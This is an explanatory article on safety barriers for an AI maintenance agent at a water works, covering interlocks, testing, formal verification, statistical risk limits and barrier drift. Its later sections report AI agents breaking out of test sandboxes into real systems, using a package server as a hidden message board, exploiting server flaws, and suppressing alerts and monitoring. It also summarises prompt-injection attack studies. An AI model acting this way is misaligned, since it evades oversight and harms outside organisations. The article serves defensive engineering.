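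The gateway is still software, so someone could misconfigure it. A one-way data link, or data diode, physically removes the return path. In a typical design, the plant's side has a light transmitter and the other side has only a receiver, so no setting on the receiving computer can send a command back. CISA recommends that plants push data out to AI systems instead of giving those systems lasting access, and that they use one-way transfer where data must cross into business networks.

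This is somewhat inconvenient. The receiver can't request a lost reading again, so the sender has to number its messages to make gaps visible, and perhaps send them twice. The agent can't request an unusual measurement from pump 3, because it gets only what an engineer has chosen to export. These limits matter little for the water-works agent, because its maintenance orders go to a server on the business network and reach the plant only when a fitter carries in a work order. If somebody installs a second connection for remote maintenance, the protection is lost.

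### Limits on the dose

Someone still has to adjust the chlorine, so the dosing controller must accept commands from the control server. An interlock blocks an unsafe command, whether an operator mistyped it or an attacker sent it after taking over the server. A trip works later. As HSE describes it, a trip detects that the plant has left its safe limits and acts to bring it back.

Some invented numbers show what these limits have to cover. The works doses a chlorine solution containing 120 grams of chlorine per litre, and the pump rate it needs is:

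pump rate (L/h) = dose (mg/L) × water flow (m³/h) ÷ 120

At a normal flow of 400 m³/h and a dose of 1.5 mg/L, the pump delivers 5 litres of solution an hour.

The control server accepts set-points, the doses that operators ask for, only between 1.0 and 2.5 mg/L, and it limits any increase to 0.1 mg/L an hour. Raising the dose from 1.5 to 2.5 mg/L therefore takes ten hours, which gives operators on more than one shift a chance to notice. Without the rate limit, one command could move the dose straight to 2.5 mg/L. The upper limit is also needed, because the same slow increase would otherwise reach 5 mg/L after 35 hours.

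Du and colleagues want limits of this kind in the firmware or control layer whenever possible, so that an unsafe request fails before it reaches the hardware. The works therefore adds an interlock at the dosing controller, set at 3.0 mg/L. The interlock measures the water flow and calculates the highest pump rate it will allow:

| Water flow | Pump rate for 1.5 mg/L | Highest rate the interlock allows | Dose if the pump ran at its full 15 L/h |
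|---|---|---|---|
| 600 m³/h (peak) | 7.5 L/h | 15 L/h | 3.0 mg/L |
| 400 m³/h (normal) | 5 L/h | 10 L/h | 4.5 mg/L |
| 120 m³/h (night) | 1.5 L/h | 3 L/h | 15 mg/L |

The pump's size physically limits the dose, but keeps it within the permitted level only at peak flow. At night, the pump could deliver five times the permitted dose. A fixed cap of 10 L/h would suit the normal flow but still allow 10 mg/L at night. The works also has a standby pump. If both pumps ran at full speed, the dose would be 6 mg/L even at peak flow, so either the interlock has to limit their combined rate or a changeover switch has to ensure that only one can have power at a time.

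The interlock depends on an accurate flow reading. If the meter sticks at 400 m³/h overnight, the interlock will allow 10 L/h when the safe maximum is 3 L/h. HSE requires protective systems to be sufficiently independent of the control system, which here means a separate flow meter whose reading the control server cannot change. A trip based on the downstream chlorine level would catch some of the remaining errors, but only after overdosed water had reached the sensor.

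How the interlock should respond is less obvious. Failing closed usually means refusing the request, but stopping the pump would send untreated water towards people's taps. If a command sets too high a rate, the interlock should ignore it and keep the last safe rate. If its flow meter fails, the interlock can no longer determine which rate is safe, so it might stop the pump and close the outlet valve. The town would then draw on stored water while an operator takes over by hand. CISA likewise wants AI-enabled processes to fall back to conventional automation or manual control, and it warns that staff who depend on AI may lose the skills for this.

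Hardware can also keep the two maintenance orders, each harmless on its own, from together stopping chlorination. The works could fit both pumps' isolating switches with locks that share a single key. Turning off one pump traps the key until that pump is back in service, so nobody can isolate the other. The locks work even if the agent's records are wrong or a fitter has started a job without an order.

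### The Therac-25

*An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes a manufacturer that replaced protections of this kind with software. Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) made the Therac-25 to treat cancer with radiation. The machine could aim a weak electron beam at the patient, or fire a far stronger beam at a metal target to produce X-rays. The strong beam was extremely dangerous if the target was not in place. An earlier model, the Therac-20, had independent protective circuits and mechanical interlocks to guard against this. AECL did not duplicate all of them in the Therac-25 and relied on the software instead.

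Between June 1985 and January 1987, six patients are known to have received massive overdoses, and several died. In March 1986, a patient in Tyler, Texas, who was due to receive 180 rads received an estimated 16,500 to 25,000, roughly 90 to 140 times as much, in less than a second. AECL had told hospitals that the machine could not overdose a patient. After a second accident in Tyler three weeks later, the hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, worked with the machine's operator until they could reproduce the fault, which they did about ten months after the first known overdose. AECL corrected the fault, but a different software error led to the accident of January 1987.

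A physicist at the University of Chicago later found a related software error in the older Therac-20. The error had blown fuses but had not overdosed anyone, because the machine's hardware circuits shut off the beam.

Operators of the Therac-25 had also become used to interruptions, because the machine often paused with an obscure error message and resumed treatment after one key press. In Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985, an operator pressed the key several times because the display showed that the patient had received no dose. The patient had actually received an estimated 13,000 to 17,000 rads. The pauses were meant to let a person catch a problem, but the staff had learned to continue after many harmless ones.

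Leveson and Turner warn against blaming the accidents on any single cause. They also criticise AECL's software engineering, its unrealistic risk assessments and its slow investigation of the early reports. The missing interlocks explain why a software error could injure a patient, though better software would also have helped. AECL's eventual corrections in 1987 included independent hardware protection and software changes.

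The water works could make the same mistake when it replaces its dosing controller. An engineer might notice that the interlock has not acted for years, because the control server refuses every set-point above 2.5 mg/L first, and propose omitting the interlock to save money. But the interlock's inactivity is evidence that the server has been blocking high set-points, and it gives no reason to think the plant would be safe without the interlock if the server failed.

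## Testing and proving a barrier before it is used

The plant needs better evidence than years without an incident before it relies on an interlock or any other barrier. Engineers can attempt the forbidden action and check that the barrier stops it. They can also prove mathematically that a program never lets the action through, or use records of an agent's earlier runs to calculate an upper limit on the risk. Each method rests on assumptions that may not hold for a real agent or plant.

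### Attempting the forbidden action

Watching the agent do its normal work is a poor test because, as Zhou and Zhang point out, a normal run can leave excessive permissions unused. A tester has to take the agent's credential, request a dose change and see what happens at the pump.

The tester should check the dosing controller itself, because a "refused" log entry records only one program's decision. Ziv Karliner, chief executive of the security company Pillar Security, similarly says in a September 2026 commentary for SC Media that teams must verify that their controls stop attempted violations. He would also test what happens when something blocks the agent's task, a tool fails, or the agent reads untrusted text meant to redirect it.

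Zhou and Zhang would count blocked attempts, violations that went through, and permitted work that the barrier refused. The last count matters because a control server with a broken connection to the dosing controller would pass any test that includes only forbidden requests. The tester can rule this out by sending the same dose change with the duty operator's credential and checking that it succeeds.

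Testers should use the rule that people approved to decide which requests the barrier must refuse, since the credential may have lost part of that rule. In Zhou and Zhang's example, a user permits an agent to send one summary to Alice, but the system issues a credential with general permission to send mail. The mail service checks this credential correctly and would still deliver the summary to Bob, and a test based on the credential's scope would not detect the error.

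Some faults appear only when requests overlap. Zhou and Zhang describe a user who authorises one purchase and an agent that hands the job to two other agents, each allowed to buy one item. Each stays within its limit, but together they buy two. At the works, two runs of the agent could each request an order to service a different chlorine pump in the same second. A checker that reads the list of open orders before either order is on it would allow both, so the tester has to send both requests at once to find the fault.

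### How much a clean run of tests shows

Suppose that a barrier fails with probability *p* on each attempt, independently of the other attempts. It passes all of *n* tests with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. To find the failure rates that a clean run makes implausible, set this probability to 5%:

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

The last step works because ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small. If the true failure rate were above 3/*n*, a clean run would happen less than 5% of the time. The tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 3/*n*.

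| Tests without a failure | Failure rate below | Time at one second each | Time at ten minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 5 minutes | 2 days |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 50 minutes | 3 weeks |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 8 hours | 7 months |

A command to the control server takes about a second, so the works could run 30,000 tests overnight. An interlock test might take ten minutes, because the water flow and the pump have to settle each time. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*. If engineers then repair the barrier, they have to restart the count, because they ran the earlier tests on a different barrier.

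The bound applies only to attempts like the ones in the test. A permission checker returns the same answer to the same call every time, so sending one call 30,000 times is only one test. Testers can instead draw calls at random from a defined range, such as every combination of tool, pump and dose that the software accepts. The failure rate is then the share of calls in that range that the checker gets wrong.

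A test's result also depends on what the testers count as a failure. If they count only overdosed water, they may miss a control server that accepts forbidden commands, because a working interlock still prevents the overdose. To measure how well the server blocks forbidden commands, they have to count every one it accepts.

### Attempts that the agent chooses

Random testing can miss a fault that an agent later finds by changing its request after each refusal. Suppose the control server wrongly accepts one in 100,000 of the possible dosing requests. A run of 30,000 random tests has a 74% chance of missing the fault. An agent that finds a wrongly accepted request can then repeat it and succeed every time. The 3/*n* bound doesn't apply to the agent's requests, because it assumes that requests are random.

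A defence against prompt injection can do much better against fixed attacks than against adaptive ones. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compares fixed attacks, which use the same templates against every defence, with adaptive attacks, which revise the injected text after observing the results. On Qwen3-4B, a small model, the most successful fixed attack on each defence succeeded 21.7% of the time on average, and the most successful adaptive attack succeeded 41.8% of the time. Some defences that did well against the fixed attacks let through up to half of the adaptive ones.

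A defence may score well against fixed attacks without contributing to the result. *AutoDojo* (2026) reports that a fixed attack succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5 only 0.3% of the time with no defence, so any defence added to that model would get an excellent score. Attacks that adapted to the defence succeeded at a meaningful rate against most of the defences that had stopped the fixed attack. Testers can check whether their attacks work by repeating them with the barrier switched off, in a copy of the system where success does no harm.

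An adaptive test gives better evidence about a determined attacker, but it doesn't produce a simple failure rate. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a test in which an attacking agent made more than 20,000 attacks on nine defence configurations over hundreds of rounds. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually broke. A filter in ordinary application code, which checked each response before the user received it, leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. Because the attacker learned from its earlier attempts, the attacks were not independent, so this result doesn't justify claiming a failure rate below 1 in 5,000 (3/15,000). It is still encouraging for barriers outside the model, although a better attacker might have found a way through.

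Published results often lack the details needed to draw either kind of conclusion. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examines zero and near-zero results from several AI developers. OpenAI's result came from repeated runs of one task. Anthropic counted tasks, with 30 attempts at each, and a report on Google's Gemini allowed between 5 and 30 attempts depending on the task. Readers cannot put these counts directly into a formula that assumes independent trials. A "0%" reported without the number of trials is even less useful, because it may be rounded.

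*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) proves that, for any fixed number of trials, a clean result is not informative evidence of safety if harm is rare enough, however varied the prompts. For example, 30,000 tests without a failure hardly distinguish a barrier that fails once in 100,000 random attempts from one that fails once in a million, because the first would pass them all 74% of the time and the second 97% of the time.

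The proof assumes roughly independent trials and does not show how much adaptive testing could improve on them. Adaptive testing would probably help less if the model recognised the test and behaved differently, since further trials would mostly show more of that behaviour. For most barriers, the works can avoid this problem by sending the forbidden requests from a script rather than from the model.

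### A proof that covers every action

A proof can cover actions that no tester would think of. Moon and Varshney (2026), in *Containment Verification*, proved limits on what an agent can do through PocketFlow, a minimal framework for running agents. They assumed nothing about how the model behaves. Their argument has five steps:

1. The framework accepts only four kinds of action, each with fixed types of argument. The model's output has to become one of these typed actions before it can have any effect.
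2. Moon and Varshney represent the model as an empty procedure that may return any typed action at all. They do this in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, which then has to consider every possible action.
3. They write a simplified version of the framework with three rules. The agent may read only files under its workspace folder, call only tools on an allowlist, and take no more than a set number of steps. Dafny checks that the starting state is safe and that no action can lead from a safe state to a forbidden event. By induction, this covers action sequences of any length.
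4. They prove that every step of a detailed model of the framework matches a step of the simplified version with the same action. The detailed model therefore cannot produce a forbidden event either.
5. Dafny translates the verified program into Python, which runs the agent.

If the model returns a forbidden action, the program records an event with no effect and continues. Dafny checked each path through the framework in 1.2 to 2.5 seconds. Writing the specification and the proof has been the slow part of such work, and Moon and Varshney had language models do most of it. An untrusted model can reasonably write the proof because Dafny checks it, but a person still has to read the rules being proved.

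For the water-works agent, the typed actions could be reading a named sensor and creating an order from an equipment number and a job. The model could write any text about chlorine, but the runtime could not turn it into a dosing action because none would exist. Moon and Varshney point out that a narrow set of actions gives a strong guarantee, while a general tool for running commands reduces the guarantee to whatever that tool allows. If one of the permitted actions is "run this command", the proof shows only that the framework passes commands on correctly.

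### Effects that bypass the verified layer

The proof protects the real system only if the typed actions are the agent's only way to affect the outside world, an assumption Moon and Varshney call effect exclusivity. It would be false at the works if the agent could also write and run its own vibration scripts, because a script can contact the control server without using a typed action. The theorem would still be true, since the verified layer would still produce no forbidden event, but it would not protect against the script. The sandbox, the network and the control server would have to stop it.

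Dafny rejects a proof when the detailed model breaks the rules, but it can't detect a route that nobody included in the model, such as the script. The proof also doesn't cover faults in Python, the kernel or the hardware, or problems with timing and concurrency. Moon and Varshney therefore recommend running the verified framework inside a sandbox.

The rules can also fail to express what people meant. The file rule that Moon and Varshney proved checks that the text of a path starts with the name of the workspace folder. Whether the path leads to a file inside that folder also depends on the file system, which the proof does not model.

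Moon and Varshney found a less obvious gap in an agent that reads documents from an approved list. Their standard template had a field for tool calls but none for documents. When the model that wrote the specification could see the agent's code, it left the tool-call field empty. The rule that every recorded tool call must be on the allowlist was then satisfied because no calls were recorded, and nothing checked the documents. This specification passed all three checks that Moon and Varshney had built to catch bad ones. When the model could not see the code, it recorded the documents as tool calls, so the rule applied to them.

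Other recent proofs have similar conditions. *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* (2026) proves that a solver blocks any action that contradicts fixed safety rules, provided the system has translated the agent's intention faithfully into formal terms. *LEANGUARD* (2026) proves that its procedure for admitting tool calls follows its formal rules. When the procedure refuses a call, it returns the violated rule to the agent and searches for an edited call that it can prove acceptable. Proofs about tool calls don't cover connections that a script opens itself.

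*Tether* (2026) is designed to close this gap. It first runs each proposed action in a disposable sandbox, observes the system calls, and lets the action proceed only if its effects comply with the policy. It can therefore catch a network connection opened by a Python script. Developers write the policies in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, and can prove, for example, that a policy never allows network access after the agent has read a sensitive file. Tether observes effects only on the agent's computer, so a plant would still have to find out what the control server does with a request.

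### A risk limit from logged runs

*Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (Baheri and Wei, 2026) uses logs, rather than a complete formal model of the system, to build a filter that limits the chance of irreversible harm during a task. Engineers first choose a few yes-or-no questions, such as whether the agent has permission to write. Each combination of answers is a state. For every state and type of tool call, the logs show how often each next state followed.

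The logs are only a sample, so the method allows for error around each observed frequency:

*β* = √((2/*n*) × ln((2<sup>*k*</sup> − 2) × *R*/*δ*))

Here *n* is the number of observations, *k* the number of possible next states, *R* the number of state-and-call pairs with an uncertain result, and *δ* the accepted chance that any error margin is too small. With 4,000 observations, two possible next states, 96 pairs and *δ* = 5%, *β* is about 0.064. Because *β* is the total margin for both outcomes, each true probability may differ from the observed frequency by up to 3.2 percentage points. If a pair has too few observations, the method assumes that any of its possible results could follow with any probability.

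The method then works backwards from the end of the task. With no calls left, the risk is 1 if harm has already happened and 0 if it has not. With one call left, the risk is that of the worst permitted call under the worst probabilities that fit the logs. Repeating this step gives an upper limit on the risk of the whole task. If the limit is above the risk budget, the method removes permitted calls until the limit is within the budget. The calculation assumes the worst choice at every step, so the limit still holds when a different model replaces the first one.

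Baheri and Wei tried this in a simulated file system, where the agent had to change a production file after getting confirmation. Harm meant changing production files through permissions gained before confirmation, or deleting something elsewhere and then using the send tool. They logged 4,000 runs of a competent scripted agent that never did either, and set a risk budget of 5% for a task of up to ten calls. They built filters from the same logs with five methods and averaged the results over 200 repetitions:

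| Method | Calculated risk limit | Harm with an adversarial agent | State-and-call pairs forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat the observed frequencies as exact | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Assess only the agent in the logs | 0%, for that agent | 100% | 0% |
| Forbid pairs seen fewer than 10 times | none | 0% | 80.2% |
| Bayesian error margins | 0% | 0% | 8.3% |
| Baheri and Wei's method | 0% | 0% | 4.2% |

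With every method, a competent agent completed the task 99% of the time, so ordinary use would not have revealed which filters were worthless. The first method failed because it assigned zero probability to anything absent from the logs. An engineer at the works would make the same mistake by concluding that the agent will never change the dose because it hasn't done so in a year of logs.

Baheri and Wei then put a filter built from the scripted agent's logs in front of seven controllers, the scripted agent and six configurations of small Qwen2.5 language models. Each controller had 150 runs, some with a hidden instruction to delete logs and mail them out. Without the filter, between 0% and 84.7% of each controller's runs ended in harm. None of the 1,050 filtered runs did. The filter also raised one model's task completion rate from 3.3% to 38.7%, because after a refusal the model went back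 for the confirmation it had skipped.

By the 3/*n* rule, these tests support a harm rate below 2% for each controller and an average below 0.29%. The calculated limit is lower but requires more assumptions, most importantly that the chosen facts contain everything in the agent's history that affects what happens next. When Baheri and Wei removed the fact about confirmation, a statistical check detected a problem in 4 of the 7 pairs it could examine. With all the facts, it found none in 15. They stress that the check can reveal an inadequate set of facts but can never prove that a set is adequate.

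If an omission means the history can still shift the probabilities of the next state by a total of *η*, the risk limit for a task of *T* calls rises by up to *T* × *η*/2. With ten calls and *η* = 0.01, that is up to 5 percentage points, the entire risk budget in the experiment. Engineers also have to list every state that a call could lead to, because the guarantee fails if they leave one out.

The method seems cautious when the facts are complete. Baheri and Wei tested it in a simpler simulation whose true risk they could calculate, and the limit held for all 100 sets of 12,000 logged runs. The limit averaged 7.4%, while the true worst-case risk was 0.8%.

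### Why the weakest evidence sets the limit

The works might have 30,000 clean tests of its control server, a proof about its runtime and only a drawing of its network. In *AI Sandboxes*, Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo (2026) propose a rule for such mixed evidence. They use "sandbox" to mean any controlled and instrumented test environment. For each claim, they grade the evidence from the sandbox as Strong, Moderate, Weak or Absent on fifteen dimensions, including the realism of the network, the range of attacks, and how well the results carry over to the real system. Unclear evidence counts as Absent.

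An assessor first states the claim, then selects every dimension whose failure alone would invalidate it. The claim gets the lowest grade among those dimensions because it depends on all of them. Only better evidence on the weakest dimension can raise the grade. For example, if the firewall in the test environment differs from the one at the plant, a million more tests in that environment would not show that the plant's network is secure.

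One of their examples, SWaT, resembles the water works. It is a water-treatment testbed with real controllers and instruments, where researchers test attack detectors. Singh and colleagues grade its evidence Strong for observation, containment and network realism. But they grade the overall evidence Weak for the claim that a detector tested there would protect another water plant, because the attacks may not represent those the other plant would face and the results may not transfer. The testbed can still support a narrower claim about how the detector performed on that equipment.

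They are stricter about agents that complete tasks with simulated tools. In their example, high task success may be well documented, but there is no evidence that permission controls would limit the agent's authority over real accounts. They therefore grade the claim that the agent is safe with real accounts as Absent.

The grades are judgements, and an assessor who wants a good result could leave out a dimension likely to score badly. Singh and colleagues add that the lowest grade is not a probability of safety, and that Strong grades on every dimension do not prove the claim. The rule is most useful for deciding what to test next.

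If an interlock keeps the dose safe whatever the agent does, the safety claim depends on the interlock rather than on how realistically the testers imitated the agent. The claim then needs separate evidence about the interlock's sensors, response time and ability to stop the pump.

### A test plan for the water-works agent

The waterworks wants to be able to claim that, whatever text the agent reads, it cannot change the chlorine dose, or stop chlorination without the duty operator's approval. Karliner recommends testing the model, tools, credentials, network access and surrounding software together. To do this, the waterworks needs a copy of the installation with the same software and network rules, but with a dosing pump that feeds a tank instead of the town's supply.

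Testing only from the agent's end would leave most of the barriers untested. If the runtime refuses every dosing call, none of the calls reaches the control server, and 30,000 refusals provide no evidence about the server. Engineers should therefore test each barrier separately, with the ones in front of it switched off:

| Part | Forbidden attempts | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Hidden instructions in repair notes, failed tools, blocked tasks | How often the model proposes a forbidden call |
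| Tools | Dosing calls, changes to plant settings, simultaneous orders for both chlorine pumps | The runtime executes none of them |
| Credentials | Dose changes with the agent's credential, and with expired, revoked and wrong-server ones | The set-point at the controller does not change |
| Network | Connections from a script to the dosing controller, the engineer's workstation and unlisted sites | Nothing arrives at the destination |
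| Interlock | Doses above 3.0 mg/L at night, normal and peak flow, and with a failed flow meter | The pump keeps to the safe rate or stops |

The model's results show how often the other barriers will have to act. For the control server, engineers can run 30,000 randomly drawn dosing requests overnight. The interlock tests are slower, so it is better to test near the limits, for example just above and below the highest permitted pump rate at each flow. Tests chosen this way do not give a 3/*n* bound, but they are more likely than random ones to find a wrong limit.

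The engineers then switch everything back on and give a capable model several days to change the dose in the copy. The model should see each refusal and be free to try something else. The engineers also have to trace whatever it produces, checking, for example, what happens when an engineer opens its script or the maintenance server processes an order. Karliner reports that his company's researchers presented seven cases in which trusted software outside a sandbox acted on a restricted agent's output and broke the intended boundary. If any attempt changes the dose, the engineers fix the fault and repeat the affected tests from the beginning. Karliner would also repeat the relevant tests after any material change to the model, tools, integrations or permissions.

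The copy may still differ from the plant. Engineers can compare the firewall rules, software versions and credential scopes on the two systems, then try a few forbidden requests on the real one. For example, they can ask to set the dose to 1.5 mg/L when it is already 1.5 mg/L. The control server should refuse the request because the agent's credential doesn't cover dosing commands. If the server accepts it, the engineers have found the fault without changing the water.

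## How barriers weaken in use and how the weakening is found

The tests at the water works show only how its barriers performed on the days the engineers ran them. Over the following years, staff will add sensors, make exceptions during breakdowns, install updates and give the agent a newer model. Any of these changes can open a route to the dosing controller, and the plant will probably keep running normally because the agent seldom tries to change the dose. Engineers call a fault that leaves a barrier ineffective without any outward sign an unrevealed failure.

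Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a fault of this kind. The company was measuring how well its Claude models could hack by having them break into simulated computers. The test machines should have had no internet connection, but some had one because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the test environment. As a result, models broke into the real systems of three organisations. The earliest cases date from April 2026, and Anthropic found them on 24 July. It reviewed 141,006 runs in which a model could have obtained internet access, and only six led to a break-in, about one in 23,500. Someone who had read 3,000 of the runs at random would probably have seen none of the six.

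### Permissions and exceptions that pile up

An agent's access tends to grow because extra permissions bother nobody. Suppose that in March the water-works agent needs readings from a new flow meter, so an engineer adds the agent's account to a group called "plant data". In June, a colleague gives that group permission to operate equipment because its technicians have to restart ventilation fans. On the control server, that permission also covers the dosing pumps, so the agent can now change the dose, although neither engineer decided that it should be able to.

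An access review, in which the owner of each account regularly confirms or removes each of its permissions, would expose this. The list has to include permissions that come from groups, since a reviewer who reads only "member of plant data" will see nothing wrong. Usage records also help, because an agent that has operated no equipment in 90 days probably doesn't need the right to do so. Some permissions are needed only once a year, so staff should be able to easily restore one that a reviewer removed by mistake.

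Reviewers also tire, as people who approve an agent's commands do, and are likely to sign a list of 200 permissions without reading it. The works can instead show them only what has changed since the last review, plus every permission that leads to the dosing pumps.

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes a larger example. OpenAI gave its research agents a shared credential for installing software from an internal package server, so that their sandboxes did not have to contact public sites. In May 2026, agents began using the credential to leave messages for one another on the server, which they could do without exploiting a software flaw. Installing packages should require only read permission, so a reviewer who compared the credential's permissions with its purpose could have found the excess permissions. OpenAI removed the shared credential from new work in early July.

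A temporary exception is a permission that somebody means to take back. Suppose a pump fails on a Saturday night, and an engineer opens the firewall between the sandbox and her workstation so that the agent's script can read a fault log there. By Monday the pump is running, and nobody has a reason to think about the firewall. Setting the firewall rule to expire automatically is safer than relying on a reminder in her diary. If the rule expires after 12 hours and she still needs it, she will notice and renew it, but nobody will notice a rule left in place after the repair.

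If older equipment can't set an expiry time for exceptions, a daily program can list every exception past its end date and send the list to the shift manager. An exception that staff renew every week has become a permanent rule and should go through the same review as any other.

### Drift and changed dependencies

Configuration drift is the gradual departure of a system's live settings from the approved ones. It happens when an engineer changes a setting by hand to fix a problem, when a replacement device arrives with factory settings, or when someone restores an old backup. Engineers can find it by comparing the two sets of settings. The works could keep the approved ones in a file that only two engineers can change. Every night, a program would read the settings from the firewall and the control server and list them side by side:

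```
                                 approved   live
sandbox to control server        allow      allow
sandbox to maintenance server    allow      allow
sandbox to engineer's computer   refuse     allow    changed 14 June
agent's dosing rights            none       none
```

The program should read each device directly, because a management console may show the settings sent to the firewall rather than the ones it applies. The agent must not be able to edit the approved file, or the same wrong entry could appear in both the file and the device's settings.

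A comparison finds nothing if the approved settings are wrong or if nobody wrote them down clearly. Anthropic and Irregular both believed that the test machines had no live internet access, and the prompt for each test said so. Either company could have checked this in seconds by trying to open an outside page from one of those machines. Anthropic acknowledges that carefully validating every internet path before the tests began would have helped reveal the problem sooner. The nightly comparison is still useful because it covers thousands of settings, including many that no tester would think to try.

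A barrier can also weaken while its own settings stay the same. The allowlist lets the water-works agent contact the maintenance server, which is safe as long as a fitter has to read and carry out each order. If an update to that server makes it pass urgent orders straight to the control server, an order can stop a pump without a fitter. The nightly comparison shows no difference because the allowlist and the agent's credential have not changed.

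To catch this, the works needs a list of everything each barrier depends on, and a rule that the barrier must be retested whenever anything on its list changes. For the dosing, the list would include the software on both servers, the network equipment, the authorisation server and the suppliers who maintain them. Retesting takes time, and staff will be tempted to avoid it by calling an update minor. Automatic tests on the copy of the plant make the rule easier to follow, since an engineer can install the update there in the evening and read the results in the morning.

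### Old flaws and more capable agents

A barrier's software may contain a flaw for years before anyone finds it. Although the software doesn't change when someone finds the flaw, the barrier then protects less because people and agents can use the flaw. Engineers can compare their list of installed software with published security notices every day and set a deadline for each update. Updates to plant equipment often have to wait for a planned shutdown. Until then, engineers can close every connection to the affected device that the plant can run without.

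Security notices don't cover unpublished flaws. In about six weeks, OpenAI's agents used at least three different flaws in the package server. OpenAI repaired the server on 5 and 6 July, after agents had used the second flaw, and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. On 8 July, agents reached the internet again through a previously unknown flaw. Closing the routes that investigators had found was poor evidence that no others existed. The server was a large program connecting a sandbox to the outside, and it had already failed twice, so it would have been more cautious to cut its outside connection until somebody had searched it for more flaws.

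Barriers also have to withstand more as agents improve. According to OpenAI, an internal research model drove most of the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. CyberScoop quotes OpenAI describing the model as "highly persistent and diligent in its work", and OpenAI had also trained it to collaborate with other agents. A sandbox that had been adequate for agents that give up after a few refusals now had to contain agents that kept trying and shared what they found.

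Part of that training took place while the agents had the improvised message board and unintended internet access. Within three days of the first repairs, they had found another way to exchange messages through the server. OpenAI's dates do not prove that the training caused this. However, The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that OpenAI found training sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment. Agents that train behind a barrier with gaps may get better at finding ways through.

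The works should therefore treat a new model as a change to the plant and repeat the adaptive tests before the model gets access to the real system. Some barriers are much less sensitive to a change of model. The interlock's limit of 3.0 mg/L depends on a flow meter and a pump, so a more capable agent has no advantage against it unless the agent can reach the interlock's settings.

### Alerts on unusual traffic

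Reviews and comparisons happen at intervals, but a monitoring program can watch an agent's traffic continuously. The water-works agent contacts three servers and might make 200 requests on an ordinary day. The program could alert the duty operator if the agent contacts a fourth machine, requests a dose change or makes 1,000 requests in an hour. Because the agent's work is regular, these alerts should be rare enough for the operator to investigate every one.

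Alerts are harder to interpret at a company that tests agents' hacking skills. On 27 June, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to scanning inside its research network. Responders traced the activity to a cybersecurity test and found that agents were using the package server as a message board and as a route to other machines. The on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop. Agents had gained administrator rights on the server the day before the alert, but the alert may have seemed less serious than it was because scanning is normal in such a test.

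OpenAI took the server offline on 5 July, after heavy traffic from the agents made it unavailable. The alert had not led to a full investigation, but the outage did.

Staff need to agree in advance how they will respond to an alert. If the rule is that any unapproved message between sandboxes stops the run, an on-call engineer doesn't have to decide in the middle of the night whether the danger justifies losing a week of work. But false alarms will also stop runs and lose work, so the rule should cover only a few clear signs.

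Agents may also interfere with the monitoring. OpenAI reported in early October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and switch off monitoring, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Monitoring records should go to a machine that the agent has no credentials for. The monitoring program can send that machine a short signal every minute, and the machine can raise an alarm if the signals stop.

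### Proof tests and their coverage

A proof test is a periodic test meant to expose hidden failures. For a software barrier, it can be a scheduled attempt at a forbidden action. Once an hour, a script running with the agent's rights at the works could repeat the harmless request to set the dose to its present value. The server should refuse, and the duty operator's screen should show an alert marked as a test. If the server refuses but no alert appears, the barrier works but the monitoring has failed. A separate program has to raise an alarm if the script stops running.

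The works can test the network limits even more often, at the start of each run. A script inside the sandbox tries to contact the dosing controller and an outside test page. If either attempt succeeds, the runtime does not start the agent.

The interlock needs a physical test. An engineer diverts the pump's output to a tank, sets the conditions for night flow, requests 4 mg/L and measures how fast the pump runs. She does this before cleaning or adjusting anything, because a relay that sticks on the first attempt may move freely on the second, and the first result shows how well the town was actually protected. Afterwards, a second person confirms that the interlock is back in service, because the test may have left it disabled.

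Few tests can find every fault. A test's coverage is the share of possible hidden faults that it would expose. Suppose that 80% of the interlock's hidden faults arise in its program, relay and wiring, and 20% in its flow meter. To save time, the engineer feeds the interlock an artificial flow signal. Her test has 80% coverage because it bypasses the meter.

If she tests every 13 weeks, a fault in the covered parts lasts 6.5 weeks on average, because it can begin at any time between two tests. A meter fault lasts until somebody replaces the meter. If that happens every ten years, the average is five years, or 260 weeks. Over all hidden faults, the average is:

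0.8 × 6.5 + 0.2 × 260 ≈ 57 weeks

She could test more often or test more of the interlock:

| Test programme | Average time a fault stays hidden |
|---|---|
| Artificial signal every 13 weeks | 57 weeks |
| Artificial signal every week | 52 weeks |
| Artificial signal every 13 weeks, and the meter with real water once a year | 10 weeks |

One extra test a year removes more than four-fifths of the time that faults stay hidden, while testing 13 times as often hardly reduces it. The percentages are invented, but a part that no test reaches will dominate the average in any similar case. The right interval also depends on how often faults arise and how often the plant needs the barrier.

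Coverage is harder to calculate for software. The hourly request tests one command on one server with one set of rights, and it would miss a fault that let the agent load a complete set of plant settings. The script can work through a longer list of forbidden requests, trying a few each hour and finishing the list every week. Nobody can calculate what percentage of all flaws these requests would detect, because undiscovered flaws can't be listed.

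### A record of each barrier's condition

Norway's offshore safety regulations require oil and gas companies to know which barriers they have, what each must be able to do, and which are out of action or impaired. The companies must repair those barriers or compensate for them. They divide each barrier into elements, which can be equipment, procedures or people's tasks, and set requirements they can check. An isolation valve, for example, may have to close within a certain number of seconds and leak no more than a certain amount.

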